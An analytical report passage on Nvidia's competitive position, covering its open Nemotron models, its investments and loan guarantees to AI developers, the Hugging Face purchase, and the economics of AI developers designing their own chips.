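Nvidia's interests diverge from the public case on competition among chips, which hurts Nvidia even though competition among models helps it. People can run Nvidia's open models on other companies' hardware, which supports the public case. But the fastest version of Nemotron 3 Ultra uses Nvidia's own 4-bit format, so the model is cheapest to run on Nvidia's newest chips. People who adopt an open model to depend less on OpenAI can therefore end up depending more on Nvidia.

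Nemotron itself probably does little to hold down the prices of closed models at present. In the pricing example, only the best free model limits what the developer can charge, and the best free models are mostly Chinese. Nemotron matters more for buyers who can't or won't use Chinese models. It also protects Nvidia if Chinese developers stop publishing their models or the US government restricts their use, because Nvidia would already have a model team and a recent model to build on.

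### Huang's doctrine and Nvidia's conduct

Huang's rule that Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible" would keep it out of any business that others are willing to run. In March 2026 he told Stratechery that Nvidia was not a "solutions manufacturer" or a service provider and never would be. His second rule is not to pick winners among AI developers. He told Patel that Nvidia began as one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics hardware. Its first design was wrong, and most people would have expected the company to fail. He doesn't trust anyone to predict which developers will succeed, so he says that when Nvidia invests in one, it invests in all of them.

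Some of Nvidia's decisions fit these rules well. When it made a deal with Groq, a company with very fast chips for running models, it licensed the technology and hired the team but didn't take Groq's cloud business. Huang says Nvidia generally fills orders first come, first served, but adjusts when a customer's data centre isn't ready. During a shortage, a company that wanted to pick winners could do that much more directly by choosing whose orders to fill first.

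Nvidia's record in cloud computing is less clear. Huang said others would always show up to do this work, but he also said that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist and Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. When Patel asked how these statements fit together, Huang replied that the companies had to want to exist and to ask for help. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that doing "as little as possible" can include helping to create the companies that do the work.

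Huang also now thinks Nvidia needs to do more than he once did. He regrets that Nvidia didn't fund Anthropic early on. Google and Amazon did, and in return Anthropic agreed to use their chips. He hadn't realised that a developer like Anthropic couldn't raise enough from venture capitalists. He told Patel that Nvidia would rather not be in the financing business, yet it later guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic too, but a commitment of that size to one developer is hard to reconcile with a refusal to pick winners.

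The purchase of Hugging Face is the clearest departure from the doctrine. Hugging Face was already the leading site for sharing models, so it didn't need Nvidia to exist. It also sells cloud services for building and running AI applications. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own a service provider, and it agreed to the deal less than six months after Huang said it would never be one. Huang's promise to keep the site open to other companies' models and chips would have been unnecessary if Nvidia had stayed out of the business. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own hardware, which Huang's promise doesn't fully address.

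Stratechery's interviewer proposed a different reading of Nvidia's strategy, in which it sells chips to the leader in a field and then offers similar technology to everyone who feels threatened by that leader. For example, Nvidia supplies chips to Tesla and provides other carmakers with a driving model called Alpamayo. Its open models for AI agents would do the same for companies worried about Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang rejected this outright. He said Nvidia has to be at the frontier of the technology and makes what it develops available to everyone, but doesn't turn it into products.

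His answer is about Nvidia's motives, and the interviewer's description still fits much of what the company does. It also fits the economics, because a chip designer earns more when trailing developers catch up with the leader. Huang's doctrine is therefore a fairly good guide to Nvidia's wish to make its money from chips and systems, but a poor one to which businesses it will enter to protect those sales.

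Customers also have to consider how long the doctrine will last, because it is Huang's personal philosophy. He left Nvidia in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Intel reassured customers partly through how it organised the company, and TSMC did so through its whole business, but Nvidia has done neither for its models.

### Dependence on the largest customers

Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or 56%, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's sales to them grew by 71% in a year, while its sales to all other data-centre customers grew by 195%, to $47.5 billion. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share was about 69% a year earlier. Nvidia now depends on them for a smaller share of its data-centre revenue, but it has about $25 billion more of their business to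 lose each quarter than a year earlier.

If Nvidia started selling a frontier model and the hyperscalers responded by moving a tenth of their purchases elsewhere, Nvidia would lose $6 billion of revenue a quarter. At the 74.8% gross margin it reported for the quarter, that would reduce its gross profit by about $4.5 billion a quarter, or $18 billion a year. The model business would have to earn at least that much, after paying for research and computing, to make up for the loss.

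For now, the actual loss would be much smaller, because other customers are waiting for chips and would buy most of those the hyperscalers turned down. To switch, hyperscalers would also need manufacturing capacity and memory for their replacement chips, and both are scarce. The threat would become serious once supply caught up with demand. A slump would therefore make it riskier for Nvidia to upset its customers, at the same time as it made training Nvidia's own models cheaper.

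Huang disputes that Nvidia depends on a few companies. Patel told him that the five largest hyperscalers account for 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang replied that they buy most of those chips for outside customers, who want Nvidia's hardware. Amazon, for example, mostly rents its Nvidia chips to others. Patel objected that many of these outside customers are OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other large developers. Huang then pointed to the tens of thousands of smaller AI companies.

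If Huang is right, a hyperscaler couldn't easily retaliate against Nvidia by refusing to buy its chips, because it would lose many of its own customers. If Patel is right, the decision to move away from Nvidia lies with a few developers that can use other chips, and a frontier model from Nvidia would compete with those same developers. The hyperscalers have mixed interests. They earn rent from free models as well as paid ones, but Google sells its own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in other companies that develop them.

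AI companies can quickly stop trusting a business partner that becomes part of a rival. SpaceX, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI then decided to withdraw its models from Cursor starting in November 2026, because it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. OpenAI was the supplier in that case and could leave fairly easily. A developer would need much longer to replace Nvidia's chips, but it might start sooner if it saw Nvidia as a rival.

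### When the restraint would break

Nvidia would have the strongest reason to compete if a few developers became powerful enough to dictate the price of chips. Suppose the single developer in the pricing example can insist on paying 30 per chip instead of 60. It then sells 35 units at 65 and earns 1,225, while the chip designer earns 350. If the chip designer then publishes a free model that is just as good, many companies can offer the same service and the developer loses its bargaining power. The chip designer can charge 60 again and earn 1,600, minus the cost of the model.

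Such a model is worth more to the chip designer as the developers become more powerful. Its value is 400 when three developers compete, 800 when there is only one, and 1,250 when that developer can also dictate the chip price. Nvidia could therefore justify spending far more on Nemotron if the market for frontier models narrowed to one or two companies, or if the largest developers could credibly threaten to use their own chips.

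Nvidia would probably start by publishing better open models, since these raise demand for chips and are easier to defend in public than a closed rival to ChatGPT. But an open model might hurt OpenAI almost as much as a closed one. In the original example, an equally good free model cuts the developer's profit from 400 to zero, whether or not Nvidia earns anything from it. Nvidia's customers may have tolerated Nemotron so far mainly because better free models exist. If Nemotron 4 matches the best models in coding and office work, Nvidia will be competing with its customers even if it gives the model away.

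A shortage of good open models would push Nvidia in the same direction. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models and no American company replaced them, Huang's rule would require Nvidia to fill the gap, because nobody else would.

Nvidia would have less reason to give its best model away if its largest customers had already moved most of their work to their own chips. It would have few sales left to protect, and it might earn more by selling access to the model than from the extra chip sales that giving it away would bring. The hyperscalers are still far from making that move, and are buying much more from Nvidia than a year ago. Nvidia withholding the weights of its best model would be one of the clearest signs of a change, because a company that profits from cheap, plentiful models has little commercial reason to withhold them.

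## Influence over AI developers through investment, credit, supply and distribution

Nvidia can affect how other companies develop AI without having a leading model of its own. It owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, guarantees some of OpenAI's future rent, decides who gets scarce chips first and has agreed to buy the main site for sharing open-weight models. Its control over chips gives it power over developers. Its financial support mostly gives it a share in their gains and losses, and there is little sign that this support lets Nvidia decide what they research or release.

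### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies

Nvidia has reportedly invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. In August 2026, Colette Kress said Nvidia had invested or committed nearly $50 billion in frontier developers, according to Asianet Newsable. Larger figures in the press cover more companies. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' shares in the nine months up to October, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026). Semafor reported in May that Nvidia had committed $90 billion to deals with developers, cloud companies and suppliers. At the end of July, Nvidia's shareholdings were worth $99 billion, including gains, and it had promised to buy another $25 billion of shares.

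Nvidia's accounts suggest that its stakes in developers bring little formal influence. US accounting rules normally require a company with significant influence over another business, for example through a board seat, to use the equity method, which means reporting its share of that business's profits and losses. In July Nvidia used this method for only $3.3 billion of investments, all in companies that finance infrastructure. It recorded its other private shareholdings, which totaled $47.9 billion, at what it had paid, adjusted for later price changes. Its notes on these investments mention no board seats or special votes.

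The equity stakes are also fairly small. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so $30 billion would buy at most about 6% of it. OpenAI may still listen to a small shareholder that also decides how soon its chips arrive, but that influence comes from supplying the chips rather than owning the shares.

Some of the investments came with plans to buy Nvidia hardware. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems, though Nvidia later settled on a much smaller investment. When Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic that November, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud computing that runs on Nvidia systems. But neither developer relies only on Nvidia. OpenAI has also turned to AMD, Broadcom and its own designs, and Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's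 chips.

Gains on the shares Nvidia holds in other companies, mostly unrealised, made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July. An analyst whom Osmonbekov cites warns that these holdings leave Nvidia "double exposed" if the boom slows, because its sales and the value of its investments would fall together.

### The Ohio guarantee

SB Energy, majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is developing the Ohio campus and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. It has to borrow a great deal to build the campus, and Nvidia's guarantee is meant to reassure lenders about what happens if OpenAI stops paying. The guarantee covers part of the cost of the site, its electricity and the buildings, which Nvidia calls "land, power and shell", but not the chips inside.

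Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* describe the terms, which work roughly as follows:

1. SB Energy finishes one of nine buildings and has it ready for use. Only then does Nvidia's guarantee for that building take effect, so Nvidia doesn't bear the risk of unfinished construction. It expects the first building in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028.
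2. Nvidia's exposure grows with each building, up to a limit of $105 billion, or an average of $11.7 billion per building.
3. The exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent over the 20 years. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.
4. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site. Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed value and what SB Energy recovers. Nvidia can also choose to take over the lease itself.
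5. OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it paid.

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed $10 billion for a building and OpenAI defaults. If SB Energy recovers only $7 billion from a new tenant or buyer, Nvidia pays the remaining $3 billion. Nvidia pays nothing if SB Energy recovers $10 billion or more, so a default would cost it little as long as other companies wanted the building.

OpenAI is most likely to default in a slump, when few others would want it. If SB Energy recovered only half of the full $105 billion, Nvidia would owe $52.5 billion. That is less than Nvidia's net profit in the quarter to October 2026, but its profits would have fallen in the slump. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would also be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

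In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware almost exclusively. Each generation of hardware could bring in $150–200 billion of revenue. At a 75% margin, that would mean a gross profit of $112–150 billion, more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. While chips are scarce, though, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else, so the exclusivity becomes more valuable once supply catches up with demand, when OpenAI might otherwise fill the buildings with cheaper chips.

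Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* gives much the same account of the deal. OpenAI had spent a year looking for other chip suppliers, and Nvidia secured the largest campus it had announced. OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere, and the published terms give Nvidia no say over the models OpenAI trains in Ohio.

If Nvidia took over the lease, it would have room for about 1.5 million of its own GPUs. This is the only way the guarantee could directly help it become a frontier developer. But Nvidia would have to pay the rent, and it wouldn't get OpenAI's models or researchers.

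Nvidia had considered guaranteeing the whole campus at once, which could have cost it up to $250 billion. When news of the talks came out in July, its shares fell by about 5%. The companies then reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns, though Nvidia kept an option to support the rest of the campus later. Google, another chip designer, has used its financial strength to help AI developers sign leases, according to Hindustan Times, so OpenAI and Anthropic have some choice about whose credit they rely on.

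### Neoclouds and outside lenders

Nvidia supports neoclouds by promising to rent capacity they can't sell. Because a neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more, Nvidia tends to be left with the capacity only when demand is weak. It warns investors that it might not be able to use or resell everything it has agreed to rent.

These commitments fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'*. Over the same period, Nvidia's guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. The earlier figure includes the Ohio deal signed in August. ABC Color reports that Nvidia had not yet had to pay anything under the guarantees.

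The neoclouds choose their own customers, so the agreements don't let Nvidia decide which developers get the capacity. But Nvidia has more influence over neoclouds than over OpenAI or Anthropic, because neoclouds have fewer other sources of chips and credit. When Kress said in November that Nvidia would keep supporting neoclouds, shares in two of them, Nebius and IREN, rose more than 10% overnight, though Nvidia's strong results probably helped. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, called neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on creating large cloud companies that won't design competing chips.

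Nvidia also wants other investors to take on more of the risk. In August it announced plans with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres. Nvidia says the firms will judge each project independently. It also says that it may support up to 25% of a project by guaranteeing part of the hardware's future value. If Nvidia supported every project at that level, it would take on $125 billion of risk, more than in Ohio. The agreements are still preliminary.

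Nvidia argues that its chips are good collateral for loans because they keep their value. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But prices during a shortage are a poor guide to what a lender could recover after a default, when many other chips might be for sale.

In a simpler form of credit, Nvidia gives some large customers with good credit ratings up to a year to pay. Partly as a result, the amount customers owed it rose from $38.5 billion in January 2026 to $63.1 billion in July.

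### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these deals circular financing, because Nvidia gives money or credit to customers who use it to buy Nvidia's chips. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports concern that the deals create artificial demand. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) says such deals could put the wider financial system at risk.

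Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to produce. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than before and holds shares in the developer instead. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has in effect given the chips away. Investors could overestimate demand for the chips even if Nvidia's accounts are correct.

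Share purchases can't explain most of Nvidia's growth, however. The $58.1 billion it spent is about 20% of its revenue over the same nine months, and some of the money went to companies that supply data centres rather than buy chips. If Nvidia's investments help developers raise much more money from others, as it argues, they also help pay for many more chips, and the effect on sales could be larger than these figures suggest.

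Kress answers that developers have plenty of demand but have grown faster than their ability to borrow. She expects excellent returns and says the risk is limited. She also said Nvidia's commitments to frontier developers were only a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. But Nvidia's total share purchases in the six months to July came to $42.4 billion, or 57% of the cash from its operations.

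Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the Ohio deal is not circular financing because "OpenAI will pay the lease." This is a weak argument, because lenders wanted a guarantee in case OpenAI doesn't pay.

Nvidia's financing of AI developers probably does little to increase its sales today, because chips are scarce and other customers would probably have bought them. But it makes Nvidia's future sales and the value of its investments depend more on the same few developers. Nvidia's other customers may depend on those developers too. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI company accounts for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. If that company ran short of money, the cloud companies it rents from would need fewer chips.

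### Who gets scarce chips

Nvidia has more direct power over developers through its chips than through its investments. Huang says it generally fills orders by date and readiness, never by the highest bid. If demand doubles next year and supply grows by 75%, Nvidia will have to choose at least one order in eight to delay.

Considering customers' readiness when allocating chips gives Nvidia some discretion. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged giving chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. This is sensible because it avoids leaving chips unused, but it favours companies that already have buildings and electricity. Nvidia helps some customers get these, so a developer with Nvidia's guarantee could have its site ready and receive its chips earlier, even if Nvidia applied the same rule to every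 customer.

Nvidia has also faced the claim that it favoured neoclouds over hyperscalers when it allocated chips. It would have a reason to, because the hyperscalers design rival chips. Its sales to other data-centre customers have grown much faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which fits the claim. But hyperscalers may have wanted fewer Nvidia chips because they were using more of their own. They also rent Nvidia hardware from neoclouds, so some of the chips that Nvidia counts as sales to other customers end up serving hyperscalers.

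Regulators have asked whether Nvidia uses scarce chips to sell its other products. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that US investigators have explored whether customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors were unfairly offered more AI chips. Kirkwood describes earlier questions about whether customers who used only Nvidia's technology got better supply and prices. These suspicions are unproven, but if they are correct, Nvidia is using the shortage to decide what else goes into its customers' data centres.

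Nvidia could also delay a developer whose plans it disliked. There is no public evidence that it has done this, and the largest developers would be difficult to delay because they rent from several cloud companies. Nvidia would have to restrict those companies as well, and Anthropic could move more of its work to TPUs. A small developer with no alternative would be much easier to delay. Nvidia could affect when a developer trains a model and how large the model is, but it would have little influence over how the model behaves.

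### The purchase of Hugging Face

Huang put the price of Hugging Face at about $12.93 billion. According to NDTV, Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the Justice Department is still looking into the deal.

Users share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on Hugging Face, and more than 200,000 companies use the site to find, test and run AI. Nvidia told investors in August that it could lose sales if people ran open models mainly on competitors' platforms. As the site's owner, Nvidia could influence which models people see first and which chips the site's tools support best. It would presumably also learn early which models companies were trying.

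Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the purchase will spread power rather than concentrate it. He thinks the companies that sell access to closed models have too much power, and that a stronger Hugging Face would give them more competition. He may be right, but the deal could both weaken OpenAI's position and strengthen Nvidia's.

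In his announcement, Huang promised to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' models and chips, but he set no time limit and named nobody outside Nvidia who could enforce the promise. Nvidia made a similar promise in December 2025 when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to that software. How Nvidia treats SchedMD's users will be some evidence of how it would run Hugging Face.

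Buying the site would give Nvidia no say over the release of the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to them directly or through cloud companies. Nvidia could make an open-weight model harder to find, but it could hardly stop anyone from releasing one. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it, and the developer could put the files on another site, although persuading 18 million users to move there would be harder.

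### Control and exposure to loss

Nvidia has the most control where it can refuse something. It can make a customer wait for chips, and the exclusivity terms of its Ohio guarantee let it keep most other companies' AI chips out of the buildings there. Owning Hugging Face would add some control over how people find and run open models. The rest of the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia's shares in developers and its agreements with neoclouds mainly expose it to losses. Nvidia can use these arrangements to help a developer grow faster, but once it has committed the money, it has little power to change what the developer does with it.

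Large commitments can also give the developer power over Nvidia. If OpenAI ran into financial trouble after the Ohio buildings opened, Nvidia might prefer to lend it more money or let it pay later for chips than to pay out on the guarantee. Nvidia has already discussed financing OpenAI's chip purchases for the site, according to Hindustan Times.

The investments also give Nvidia a reason not to compete with the companies it has funded. If a frontier model from Nvidia took enough business from OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the value of a $50 billion holding by 20%, Nvidia would lose $10 billion. The lost business would also make a default in Ohio more likely. Nvidia would be unlikely to tie so much of its own money to its customers' success if it planned to overtake them soon.

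## AI developers that design their own chips

Google already designs leading AI chips and trains leading models on them, so one company can do both. But Google started as a user of AI chips, not a supplier. It designed a chip to run its own services that needed AI, and began selling the chip for use outside its own data centres only about a decade later. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have since designed their own chips, and Anthropic is hiring people to do the same.

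### From voice search to Gemini

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech recognition would double the computing its data centres had to do. Google designed the TPU to do this kind of work more cheaply and put the first ones into its data centres in 2015. They could run models but not train them. Google added training with the second version in 2017, started renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018 and trained the first Gemini models on them in 2023.

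Patel described a TPU to Huang as mainly a large "systolic array", and a GPU as more flexible. A systolic array is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours instead of sending them back to memory after each step. The first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid, so it could fetch a number once and use it in up to 256 multiplications. Google could accept a more specialised chip because it knew what it would use it for. Nvidia also sells to physicists and drug companies, so it needs a chip that suits them too.

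Google designs its TPU with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. In April 2026 Broadcom agreed to develop and supply future generations of the TPU, and to provide networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until 2031, according to a filing described in Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026).

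Until this year, customers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. In April 2026 Google said it would also ship them to selected customers' data centres, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026). The Standard's *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat* (2026) reports that Google recorded its first revenue from direct sales in the quarter to June, but expected most of the money from these agreements in 2027. By October Google Cloud had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers, according to its chief executive, Thomas Kurian. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, adds that Oracle and Crux AI will offer TPUs too. Google is therefore becoming a merchant designer and, like Nvidia, now has to choose between using its chips and selling them.

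### Anthropic's use of TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic is the best-known outside user of TPUs. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million more during 2026, which would draw over a gigawatt of power. In April 2026 it agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity starting in 2027. That would be roughly 3 million TPUs at the same power per chip, though newer chips usually draw more power.

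Broadcom is more than a design contractor here. Some of the new capacity will come through Google Cloud, but Broadcom will supply some of the TPUs itself. It will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warned of potential conflicts of interest from the loan in its filing for a stock-market listing. Much like Nvidia in Ohio, Broadcom now has a large customer whose failure would do it serious financial harm.

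Anthropic also relies on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. In April, ITPro described Amazon as Anthropic's primary training partner. The two companies worked together throughout 2025 on Project Rainier, a cluster of a million chips. The project's Indiana site had 910 megawatts running by October 2026, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic also rents more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and in July it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026).

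Claude's success is some of the best evidence on how much a model developer gains by designing its own chip. Google designs the TPU, knows it better than anyone, and can plan Gemini and the next TPU together. Anthropic, a TPU customer, trained Claude partly on the same chips, and for much of 2026 its models were ahead of Google's. Any advantage Google got from co-design was too small to keep a customer from overtaking it, though the two companies differ in too many other ways for this to prove that co-design is worthless.

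### How Google divides its chips

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said in October 2026 that Google allocates computing power to Google DeepMind's frontier research before planning for its other businesses. He called this "forgoing short-term revenues" but gave no figure for the lost sales or for DeepMind's share of the computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). This priority evidently doesn't give DeepMind most of the chips, since Epoch AI estimated its share at only about a third at the end of 2025.

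Google's contracts also limit how far it can favour its own models. At the end of June its cloud customers had signed up for $514 billion of future services, more than five years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Google plans its computing two to three years ahead, so it can put DeepMind first when it decides what to build and which new contracts to sign, but it can't easily take back capacity it has promised to a customer like Anthropic. Pichai said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

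Some Google researchers have felt the shortage more than Pichai's description suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers, and that Google's search and cloud divisions also compete for TPUs. Andrew Dai, who left to found a startup, said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Google offered another researcher, Anna Goldie, more computing power to stay, but she left, and her startup has since found about as much elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and that he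 left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

Google is short of computing power for its customers too. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it couldn't meet the demand. Although Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, it also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, a rival AI developer, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, nearly five times the March price of a one-year H100 rental, although these GPUs are probably newer and faster.

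SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, thought in August that the cloud business had won this contest, according to a summary of its argument in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026). DeepMind had just replaced its chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who started the TPU project, had left with several other leading researchers. SemiAnalysis blamed DeepMind's decline on departures from its reinforcement-learning team and very inefficient use of computing power, and gave Google almost no chance of having the best model again. Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June, and moved much of its computing power to Gemini 4.

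The forecast now looks too pessimistic, since Google rejoined the leading group when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. SemiAnalysis was more accurate about the cloud business. Its revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the quarter to September, and its operating profit tripled. Google could provide more computing capacity for both its own AI development and its cloud customers because it was buying so much. It spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment that quarter, and its total spending exceeded what its operations brought in by $9.1 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Few companies could afford to fund both a frontier developer and a chip business like this.

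### Chips from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others

OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026, presumably the project that Patel had called Titan. OpenAI designed it to run finished models (inference) rather than train them. Broadcom helped turn the design into a chip and supplies the networking. OpenAI says development took nine months from design to production. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from hiring the first engineers to sending the design for manufacture, which is still very fast.

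A company's first chip is usually uncompetitive, but SemiAnalysis tested OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, in OpenAI's laboratories and found that on several open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip SemiAnalysis had been able to test. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) attributes this to designing the hardware and software together. OpenAI's own results show up to 1.9 times as much work per watt (Free Press Journal, *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'*, 2026). However, OpenAI compared the chip mainly with Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and Nvidia was already selling large numbers of its next generation, Rubin, before OpenAI had deployed Jalapeño widely.

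Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said a developer can't co-design chips well with an outside supplier because the developer's models contain so much secret research. This supports the view that Nvidia learns less from its customers than it would need to. Ho also said OpenAI's Jalapeno inference chip would work for anyone, but that OpenAI would need all it could get for "a good long time" (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026)). OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom AI chips by the end of 2029, according to HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*.

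Anthropic confirmed in August that it was building a chip team, but gave no date for a chip. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic has talked with Samsung about manufacturing and that Meta plans to start producing its next chip in September. Meta has used its chips mostly to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's Maia chips mainly run models in its cloud.

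SpaceX also wants to manufacture chips. It plans to build a factory called Terafab in Texas with Tesla. The first phase should cost $16.8 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *SpaceX特斯拉斥資逾5400億 在德州合作建AI晶片廠*. The eventual cost could reach $119 billion. Intel has joined the project and TSMC is discussing a partnership (Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026)). The chips are for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and for data centres in space. For now, SpaceXAI depends entirely on Nvidia for its main data centres in Memphis, which had about 780,000 Nvidia GPUs in late September.

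| Company and chip | Designer | Manufacturer | Main use | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | Google with Broadcom | TSMC | Training and running models | More than 100 large outside customers; 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026 |
| Amazon, Trainium | Amazon | TSMC | Training and running models | About a million chips in Project Rainier |
| Microsoft, Maia | Microsoft | TSMC | Running models | Unclear |
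| Meta, MTIA | Meta with Broadcom | TSMC | Recommendations, running models | New generation due in production in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | OpenAI with Broadcom | TSMC | Running models | First deployment due by the end of 2026; 10 gigawatts planned by the end of 2029 |
| Anthropic, unnamed | Anthropic, which is still hiring | Undecided | Running Claude faster and more efficiently | None yet |
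| SpaceX and Tesla, several | SpaceX and Tesla | Terafab, for future chips | Robots, cars, data centres in space | None from Terafab yet |

TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, and it makes Nvidia's too. A developer that designs its own chip still has to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

### What a custom chip saves

A developer that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but it usually pays someone else's. If a chip costs c to produce and the seller's gross margin is m, then

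price = c ÷ (1 − m)

Patel suggested to Huang that because Nvidia's margin is 70%, a custom chip could be much worse than Nvidia's and still be worth having. Huang answered that margins on custom chips are about 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?" If both chips cost c to produce, Nvidia's would sell for 3.33c and the custom chip for 2.86c, a saving of 14%. If designing the chip costs $1 billion, the developer has to replace about $7 billion of Nvidia purchases to recover that.

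Huang's 65% margin for custom chips is plausible given Broadcom's results, but it may be too high. Broadcom reported a gross margin of about 67–68% for its semiconductor business in the second half of its fiscal 2025. That figure includes networking and other chips, and Broadcom has told investors that custom accelerators earn somewhat lower margins than most of the rest. Nvidia's own margin has also been nearer 75% than 70% this year. Correcting either figure makes custom chips look better relative to Nvidia's.

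| Nvidia's margin | Partner's margin | Saving | Purchases replaced to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 14% | $7.0 billion |
| 75% | 65% | 29% | $3.5 billion |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | $2.0 billion |
| 70% | No partner | 70% | $1.4 billion |

A few points of margin make a large difference because a chip's price is its production cost divided by one minus the seller's margin. Raising Nvidia's margin from 70% to 75% doubles the saving. The last row shows the limiting case, in which a developer does all the design work itself and deals directly with the foundry. That developer would need a much larger chip team, so its programme would probably cost more than $1 billion.

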